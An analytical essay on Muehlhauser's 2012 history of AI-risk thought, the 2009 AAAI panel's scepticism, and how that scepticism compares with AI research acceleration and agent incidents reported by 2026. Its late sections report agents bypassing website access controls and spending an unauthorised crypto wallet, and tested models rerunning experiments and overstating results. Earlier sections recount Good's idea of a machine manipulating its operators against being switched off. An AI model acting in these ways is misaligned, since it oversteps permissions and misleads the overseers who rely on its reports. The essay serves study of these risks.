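# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 survey "AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far"

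## What the survey says and why it was written

"AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far" is a history of the worry that artificial intelligence might escape human control, and of what people had done about it by early 2012. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. He was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up in 2000. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid process in which machines design ever better machines. Three years before the survey, a panel of leading AI researchers had considered the same worry and been much more sceptical.

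A few other terms recur. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion so fast that people have little time to react. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks people can, and a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people at those tasks. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Machine ethics is the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, and it mostly concerns machines with limited abilities.

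The survey was published in March 2012, by the 31st at the latest. In it, Muehlhauser describes the institute's output "as of March 2012". On the afternoon of 31 March, he posted a companion timeline under his username, lukeprog (2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and referred to the survey as "the previous post".

The survey was one instalment of a series, "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis". Muehlhauser opened the series with a question from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, about the direction in which people should nudge the future to improve the odds of a good intelligence explosion. The candidate answers included raising awareness, forming a team to build Friendly AI, finding ways to confine an AGI, and "differential technological development", or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Because nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep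 the best, Muehlhauser thought the choice had to rest on prediction. The survey was groundwork for that, with the stated purpose merely to "bring everyone up to speed", and he left the strategic questions for later. Muehlhauser (2012) raised some of them on 1 April in *AI risk & opportunity: Questions we want answered*, where he asked how to lower the risk of an AI arms race, how to attract money to the field, and how anyone could be sure that a Friendly AI team would stay altruistic.

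### Good's argument and the other early warnings

Muehlhauser begins with Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would eventually find themselves "the inferior race". Fiction writers took up the idea. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill all but one human. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), a thinking machine has the task of making a better thinking machine, and the more it improves itself, the faster it advances. Muehlhauser suggests this may be the earliest description of recursive self-improvement. In Isaac Asimov's robot stories, rules of conduct that look sensible go wrong.

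The scientists come next. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. But Burden (2023) describes most thought on human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, and notes that Turing admitted in his 1950 paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

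I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, did offer an argument. He sketched it in 1959 and gave it its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. Muehlhauser's quotation stops there, but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

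Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, but not that each generation will improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain of *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the round before. The total gain levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1, and grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Good gave no reason to expect one value of *r* over another, and he did not say how long a round would take. Muehlhauser doesn't discuss this question either, except to note that the economist Robin Hanson expects a slower and more gradual process than Yudkowsky does.

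In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and proposed an association to discuss them. Muehlhauser says no such association existed until 1991 (the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists) or 2000 (his own institute), depending on what one counts.

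In the same 1970 paper, Good answers the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off, and lukeprog quotes his answer at length in the timeline. Good argues that the machine could recommend its own operators, picking older men who would not mind losing their jobs. It could also recommend paying them well, and later replace them with robots. He concludes that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

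Muehlhauser quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on getting a machine's motivation right. Minsky argued in 1984 that when we let a servant choose how to do something, the risk of accidents grows with the range of methods available. He also argued that people's goals are themselves ambiguous, not well-defined wishes that they merely fail to put into words. He saw the greatest danger in goal-seeking programs built to make themselves more powerful, because a slight accident of design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

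The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the danger but concluded that people have little choice but to press on with AI. He wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but so do viruses, asteroids and much else, and a bigger and more competent culture is better at spotting such threats and dealing with them. Muehlhauser also quotes Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI who granted in 1987 that superintelligences could quickly follow if artificial intelligences were possible at all. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, had roughly estimated that about ten years after the first human-level AI there might be ten thousand copies of it, with a combined capability close to that of the whole computer science community.

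Muehlhauser finds it "rather alarming" that the early AI scientists who expected success between the 1950s and the 1970s showed so little interest in safety. He thinks humanity was lucky that these scientists underestimated how hard the work was.

### From mailing lists to institutes

The modern period begins with Vernor Vinge, whose novels and 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" made Good's idea popular. Muehlhauser thinks Vinge probably did more than anyone else to get people talking about AI risk. Much of the discussion took place on two mailing lists, the extropians list from 1991 and SL4 from 2000. Participants included Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg (later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford) and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. They discussed Friendly AI years before it appeared in academic publications, along with "Oracle AI" (a system that only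 answers questions) and "Nanny AI" (a global system that would delay anything more powerful until people understood it better).

Philosophers and AI researchers at universities were meanwhile producing a separate literature on whether machines could have moral value and how to make narrow systems behave ethically. This work went by names such as artificial morality, computational ethics and robot ethics. Muehlhauser groups all of it as machine ethics and reports a "significant communication gap" between it and the writing on AI risk. He says machine ethicists had done little work on radically self-improving AI, hard takeoff, AI as an existential risk, or wireheading, where a system gets hold of its own reward signal instead of doing the job the reward was for. That left these questions to the futurists from the mailing lists.

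He then narrows the history to three of them. Yudkowsky gets by far the most room, for which Muehlhauser apologises, explaining that the two of them work together. The survey covers Yudkowsky's childhood test scores, the page of Vinge that set his course, and the gathering in May 2000 where the idea of an institute came up. But Muehlhauser also criticises Yudkowsky's main early work, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He calls it brilliant for taking on the problems that machine ethicists had ignored, but frustrating because it was disorganised, invented its own vocabulary and cited almost nobody. He names more than thirty earlier works that it could have cited. As late as 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, so far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic to cite, and the first half of the survey reads as a long reply to that remark.

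The survey then turns to the institute itself, which for years existed mainly to support Yudkowsky's research. Muehlhauser dates the organisation "as we know it today" to a $100,000 donation from the investor Peter Thiel in February 2006. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky and several collaborators worked on the mathematics they thought Friendly AI would need. They published almost none of it, partly because they feared speeding up AGI before safety had caught up. From 2006 to 2009, Yudkowsky blogged nearly every day about reasoning and its failures. This mattered for AI because humanity might get no second chance, so people would have to reason well beforehand instead of learning by trial and error. LessWrong grew out of those posts.

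The survey presents Hanson as the dissenter with a conventional career, who went from physics to AI work at Lockheed and NASA and then to economics at George Mason University. He doubts a hard takeoff, and he sees conflict between people and machines as part of a more general pattern in which faster change increases conflict between generations. The survey portrays Bostrom as a philosopher who wanted philosophy to make predictions. In 1997 he was already asking whether a superintelligence would talk its way past people's precautions, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. He became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. By Muehlhauser's account, it and the Singularity Institute were the only two major research institutes focused largely on existential risk in March 2012.

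A section headed "AI Risk Goes Mainstream" collects evidence of wider attention. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, predicted in 1997 that machines would pass human intelligence within a couple of decades and threaten human existence. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for people to give up developing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about all three, devoted a chapter of his 2005 bestseller to existential risks, though Muehlhauser calls his treatment of AI cursory. Kurzweil expected AI to reflect human values because it would develop inside human bodies, brains and markets. The philosopher David Chalmers brought the subject into analytic philosophy in 2010. "Mainstream" is too strong a word for much of this list. Joy and Kurzweil had large audiences, but apart from Chalmers and a special issue of the *Journal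 of Consciousness Studies*, there is little evidence that academic specialists had taken up the question.

### What people had done by 2012

Muehlhauser closes by asking what two decades of discussion had produced, and sorts the answer under five headings.

- **Talking:** hundreds of thousands of hours of it, by his estimate, for which he gives no basis.
- **Organization:** the mailing lists, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's two programmes at Oxford.
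- **Resources:** some wealthy people and thousands of others willing to put money or effort into the problem.
- **Outreach:** publications, talks and conversations with AGI researchers, some of whom had come to take safety seriously.
- **Research:** mostly attempts to become less confused about what the problem was, with some technical work on decision theory and on the mathematics of AI goals.

Muehlhauser ends the survey by admitting that most of the known problems "aren't even well-defined at this point". For a list of them, he refers to an overview he wrote in 2011, probably *So you want to save the world* (lukeprog). A reader had already asked how he could sound so certain that machine superintelligence would decide the planet's future this century when he also said that the problems were poorly defined and the solutions unknown. The two claims are compatible, since a person can be confident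 that a danger is serious without being able to state it precisely. But that confidence then needs a basis other than the research, and in 2012 it came mainly from Good's argument and others like it.

Muehlhauser never states a thesis, but his material supports a fairly strong one. By 2012 the worry about AI was almost 150 years old. A Victorian novelist, a founder of computer science, a founder of AI, and a mathematician who thought little of AI's prospects had all voiced it. Most of the people building AI, who were best placed to act, had not acted. If Good was even roughly right, two small institutes and some mailing lists were a poor response.

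### The companion timeline and what readers made of the history

The timeline of 31 March organizes the same material by idea instead of by person. It has thirteen dated entries, from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993, and lukeprog introduces it by saying that the ideas developed gradually over many decades and were not suddenly invented by a "Few Great Men". Several entries add to the survey. In 1949 John von Neumann lectured on a threshold of complexity above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and used the word "explosive" for it. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any nation that let a superior machine make its decisions would come to dominate the world, so other nations would have to hand control to machines too or submit. Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* features a program that spreads between computers, improves itself, and fakes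 its own death to gain power in secret.

Wei Dai, whose question had launched the series, told Muehlhauser on 1 April that the post might not have been worth the time. He said that few LessWrong readers cared about history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had which idea didn't seem to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied the same day that his assistants had done most of the work. He added that an accurate history reduces unwarranted hero worship and helps people predict how often others will reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he reported finding none.

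The point about hero worship has some support. One reader said, apparently half in jest, that the survey had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent. The history itself gives less support to the claim about independent discovery. Good had worked with Turing. Minsky's warning appeared as an afterword to a story by Vinge, Vinge drew on Good, and Yudkowsky found his vocation by reading Vinge. This looks more like an idea passing between acquaintances and readers than like many separate discoveries, and the timeline's own introduction describes ideas that "passed from mind to mind". Estimating how often people reach the conclusion would also require counting those who thought about advanced AI and did not reach it, including the early AI scientists whose silence alarmed Muehlhauser. He does not attempt this count. The history was still useful as a reference, and LessWrong's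 wiki article *History of AI risk thought* summarizes the series.

Other complaints concerned tone. One reader laughed on finding that the third major heading was "Eliezer Yudkowsky" and that the text below called him "an exceptionally bright kid". The same reader suggested a heading about his contributions instead, because outsiders already accused the community of worshipping him. Another compared the survey to a high-school history textbook that treated living colleagues like George Washington. A third begged Muehlhauser to stop calling the community's decision theory "the most advanced work" of its kind, and added that Muehlhauser had credited the online discussions with results that were Yudkowsky's own.

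The present text differs slightly from what these readers quote, so Muehlhauser evidently revised it. He now calls Yudkowsky just "a bright kid", though the percentile score that follows is still there. He describes the decision theory as "interesting" instead of "advanced", and he now says that Yudkowsky's paper summarises "his earlier results" and mentions the newer work on LessWrong separately. One reader also complained that Vinge was about the only science fiction writer in the survey. Čapek, Campbell and Asimov all appear in it today, so either that reader had skimmed or Muehlhauser added them afterwards. He kept the heading with Yudkowsky's name. He also still calls Vinge a "novelist". Vinge was a professor of computer science too, and a reader had asked Muehlhauser to call him that, fearing that people would dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

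## What the AI researchers' panel concluded in 2009

The sceptics were the members of the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. In August 2009 they published a short interim report on its findings.

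### Who sat on the panel and how it worked

Horvitz explained his motive in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), saying that so many people were voicing concern about intelligent machines that computer scientists would eventually have to make some sort of statement. AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities and to respond to fears of losing control of them. It also asked whether the field needed guidelines for research or policies to constrain autonomous systems. The brief cites Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, so the panel started from the same argument that runs through Muehlhauser's survey.

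Grosz and Stone, who both sat on the panel, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended it as a largely internal reflection on the state of the field. The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. None were from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

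The members split into three groups, which covered long-term concerns and control, nearer-term challenges, and ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months, and then nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The first public account came on 15 July in an hour-long session at IJCAI, the field's main international conference, which announced the session in *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

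Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) say they chose the same site partly for this association, but mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". Like the biologists, they wanted to act responsibly as scientists, and they hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975. But they thought AI's gradual progress, which its own scientists called somewhat disappointing, was unlike the sudden new ability to alter genes, which was urgent enough that biologists had recently halted some experiments. The 1975 meeting led to guidelines under which the experiments could continue, while the AI panel's interim report proposes no guidelines.

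### What the three groups found

David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on long-term concerns. It reviewed popular expectations of AI, from Kurzweil's technological utopia to stories of robots escaping control. The group thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to shorter-term challenges that people could act on.

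The panel broadly agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the full range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that distinguished between different kinds of accelerating intelligence. They expected this technical work to show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. The request for a better definition was sensible, since Good had left open how much each redesign would add to the next.

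The group on nearer-term challenges, led by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, produced the most practical findings. It called for more research on using AI to protect privacy while letting companies tailor their services, and for systems that work alongside people, pass control back and forth smoothly, and can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Its main warning was that criminals and hostile governments might use future malware that learns about a person over a long period, reasons about what it has learned, and then secretly does serious damage. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks but recommended starting work on defences before any evidence of them appeared.

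Campbell (2009), in the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, describes the example panel members had in mind, a smartphone virus that would silently monitor the phone owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details. It would then impersonate the owner with little or no help from the thieves who planted it. Most of the researchers thought they could build one themselves, and Mitchell said that if they could, organised crime could too.

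David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the group on ethics and law. It asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes damage that nobody foresaw, and whether existing law was adequate for machines that choose medical treatments or weapons targets, or advise people who do. It also considered machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings. Horvitz had recently built one that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen told her it was sorry to hear that. A physician told Horvitz this was a great idea, saying he had no time for it himself. The group recommended more research in this area, with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars taking part.

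### Why the panel was comfortable

In 2009 there was a good case for putting the long-term worry second. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalls that researchers had developed methods for planning, search and learning on the assumption that the machine would be given a description of its surroundings, but for fifty years nothing supplied one well. Even Stanley, Thrun's celebrated self-driving car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Most research did not aim at general intelligence either. Panel member Tom Dietterich told Campbell that the field was building "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow task. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future because few if any projects could lead to a self-improving system.

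Anyone designing safeguards for a superintelligence in 2009 would have been designing them for a machine that nobody knew how to describe. Muehlhauser similarly conceded in 2012 that most of the known problems were not well defined. Researchers could, however, start work at once on privacy, malware and the handover of control. Some of that work might also help with more capable systems later, since a machine of any ability is easier to control if it can explain its goals and people can verify its behaviour.

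Alarm had drawbacks as well. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) argues that people die because useful AI is adopted slowly in fields such as healthcare, and that these losses will probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people have raised. If he is right, a scare that held AI back could cause more deaths than it prevented.

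Selman adds that the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This point is weaker, because who issues a warning has little bearing on whether it is true, unless judging it requires expertise that outsiders lack. Some of the warnings, including Minsky's, had also come from within AI.

### The missing rationale

A more serious weakness of the interim report is that Horvitz and Selman write of "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" but never give it. They mention disappointing progress only to explain why 2009 was less urgent than 1975. The point about the lack of self-improving projects appears in Campbell's article, not in the report, and it supports only a claim about the foreseeable future. It gives no reason to think an explosion unlikely once somebody starts such a project.

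Campbell also reports the members' views on timing, which the chairs left out. The members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. With estimates this far apart, a phrase such as "low likelihood" means little without a date, because the same person could think an intelligence explosion very unlikely by 2020 and quite likely by 2060. Horvitz and Selman give neither a date nor a probability.

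The long-term group wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, while some panelists were asking for research into how likely they were. People can consistently hold a provisional view and still want to improve it, but the case for reassuring the public would have been much stronger after that research.

A final report could have filled these gaps, but there is no sign that one ever appeared. The chairs wrote in August 2009 that it had not yet been issued. Horvitz and Selman (2012) still said so in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a reprint of their summary in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. In 2014 Horvitz described the panel's work at length and mentioned no final report. AAAI's page on the panel, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, has only the chairs' report and the slides from the July 2009 briefing.

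### Disagreement inside and around the panel

Some opinions differed sharply from the "overall skepticism". The clearest dissenter was McAllester, who chaired the group that reported this skepticism. In his blog post *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) recounts a conversation in which McAllester described two milestones. At the first, which he called operational sentience, people would converse easily with computers. They would notice the change when automated help lines became helpful. The second was an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better one. McAllester would not commit to a date for machines out-thinking people, but he said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed, because he believes that human self-awareness and reasoning are beyond any machine and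 that a singularity will never come. He offered no argument for this, and his readers pressed him for one in the comments.

A LessWrong reader later emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had made progress on "sharing the rationale". McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," although the absence of such projects had reassured most of the panel.

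Horvitz said that thinking a virtual receptionist could lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747. But when an interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings" about it.

Later summaries by members also make the panel sound more divided than the interim report does. Grosz, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the findings that people in the field disagreed about loss of control and about dystopian or utopian futures. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, records "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", along with research guidelines and the relevance of containment. The interim report does not mention containment, though the newspaper story of July 2009 had said that some research might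 take place in a high-security laboratory. Grosz and Horvitz prepared these slides six or seven years after the meeting, and hindsight may have shaped what they included. But McAllester's remarks date from July 2009, so the disagreement already existed then.

The 2012 reprint came with two commentaries. In his, Vinge had good reason to object to the panel's scepticism but did not address it. He focused on points of agreement, above all the value of better tools for collaboration, which he considered the most important measure for a good outcome. He wrote that there was no need for lone voices calling attention to the singularity, because more and more people would become involved, mostly for happy reasons.

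Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the panel's interim report. He thought it reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, which had confined the panel to a narrow idea of AI. He argued that a breakthrough might still come in the not so distant future, and cited deep learning, then a niche inspired by brain research, as an example of where new ideas were coming from. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to ask how long people would be able to control them. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel did not show that the panel had the odds wrong, but he argued that slow progress in the past is poor evidence about a field where a single new idea could change the pace. The interim report does not address this argument.

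### How the news travelled

Most people first heard of the panel from a front-page story in The New York Times, about a month before the interim report. In it, John Markoff described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research. A picture of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" The chairs instead described a panel that shared "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI. Details later in Markoff's story are closer to the chairs' account. The researchers thought that machines like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, were a long way off, and they worried more about crime and jobs. Horvitz likened technologists' enthusiasm for the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, said the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

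The story may also have made the panel's remit look narrower than it was. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) first concluded from it that the meeting had dealt with near-term issues and did not sound terribly interesting. Two weeks later its author read the official brief, which mentioned Good and loss of control, and wrote, "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed."

People concerned about AI risk also knew of the panel. Wallach and Allen (2009) posted the list of members in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* three days after the newspaper story. LessWrong readers had discussed the interim report by May 2010, and one complained of finding nothing from the panel to justify its position. The Singularity Institute's own reasons were not easy to find either. In another LessWrong exchange, a critic criticized Yudkowsky for neither writing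 up his key arguments for standard journals nor asking researchers like Horvitz for theirs. Yudkowsky answered that he would gladly explain himself if Horvitz came with questions, but that he had not spent a huge amount of effort on getting senior researchers' attention because he did not expect them to give him any.

Muehlhauser's survey has a section on AI risk going mainstream, but it does not mention the panel, through which the AI profession formally assessed that risk. It does cite a book by Wallach and Allen and a 1994 paper co-written by panel member Oren Etzioni. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had skipped many important events and asked readers to suggest additions.

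## How the panel's judgement compares with the record to 2026

Horvitz and Selman gave no dates or probabilities for the panel's doubts, so later events can weaken those doubts but can hardly refute them. The panel's nearer-term warnings are easier to check.

| View in 2009 | Record by late 2026 | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely | AI is helping one leading company improve its models about twice as fast as before, but people still direct the research | Weaker than in 2009, not refuted |
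| Few if any projects could lead to self-improving AI | Leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers | Out of date |
| Large-scale loss of control is unlikely | AI agents have entered outside systems without permission, but no large-scale loss of control has occurred | Open |
| Criminals may use software that learns about its victims | Extortionists and state-backed hackers were using AI agents by 2025 | Right, and early |
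| Machines should explain their reasoning and goals | Models write out their reasoning, but not always faithfully | Right about the need, which remains |
| Machines that seem to care raise ethical problems | Some users have become attached to chatbots | Right, and early |

### Faster research and the intelligence explosion

The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to transform the world but disagreed about how, and they debated this on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, a few months before the panel met at Asilomar. Yudkowsky thought that with a few deep insights, a small team might build a system that improved itself from below human level to far above it, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought that intelligence depends on a large stock of knowledge and many small tools. He expected no single project to get far ahead, because innovators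 copy and trade with one another. He still expected rapid change. Economic growth had jumped with farming and again with industry, and he thought that after the next jump the world economy might double every few weeks or months.

So far Hanson has been closer on where progress comes from. Several large companies stay within months of one another, and their models learn from a very large amount of human writing. Yudkowsky has been closer on generality, since one kind of system, a large neural network, now writes software and proves theorems, while Hanson had expected more specialised tools. Their main dispute is still unsettled because no AI system has yet taken over its own development.

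Part of the rationale missing from the panel's report appeared six years later in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). In it, Dietterich and Horvitz argued that a runaway chain reaction of self-improvement conflicts with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder as they grow. They allowed that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. This argument is better than one based on disappointment with past progress. But complexity theory mostly describes the hardest cases of a problem, and a machine could far outdo people without solving those.

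The best evidence on the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

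A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, attributes progress partly to more computing power and partly to better methods. If each used to supply half of it and computing power keeps growing as before, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the output with no extra computing power requires nine times the effective labour. She allows for methods arriving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and have already used up several months'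 worth of them at the faster rate. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelve times.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate of acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden step up and no lasting change of pace, but the steady acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are added. He thinks fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear.

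Outsiders also cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but the redactions make the danger harder to judge.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra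 thought, based on METR's findings, that it already had.

Work by Epoch AI, a research group, suggests the opposite. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. The technique, self-distillation policy optimisation, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

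Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

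*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much of AI research it is not. This is compatible with METR's finding, because researchers can work much faster if AI does most of the programming and runs the experiments, even though they still have to choose the questions and catch the bad results. Epoch's test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

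Part of Good's argument therefore has support. Machines now speed up the design of better machines, well before any surpasses people at everything. A hard takeoff also needs each round of improvement to yield at least as much as the last (*r* of 1 or more, in the terms used earlier), and the rounds to be short. One doubling of the pace is not enough to estimate *r*. Cotra points out that because ideas get harder to find, the help from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Progress accelerates again if that help grows faster than this, and the gain fades if it grows more slowly. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year, but a second and third doubling would be much stronger evidence than the first.

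Some panelists asked in 2009 for technical work on this question. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, still describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as less reliable than most people realise, and they call for experiments. The panel's scepticism was defensible as a provisional view, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds, because leading AI companies now say they are building automated researchers, as Owen and Bye note.

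### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). An agent here is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June.

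In one case, an agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. It repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Far more outside organisations are involved than there are published reports. OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, some of which may turn out to be trivial. The harm in the cases described above was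 real but limited to data taken and money spent without permission.

The panel doubted that there would be a large-scale loss of control, and these incidents fall well short of that. OpenAI could still investigate its models, cut off their access to the live internet during training and testing, and pause training, which Parekh says it did twice between July and late September. The agents in the two cases above were trying to finish a task and ignored limits that got in the way. Nothing in either case suggests that they were seeking power for its own sake. Their behaviour fits rather well with Minsky's 1984 warning that accidents become more likely as a servant gets a wider choice of methods.

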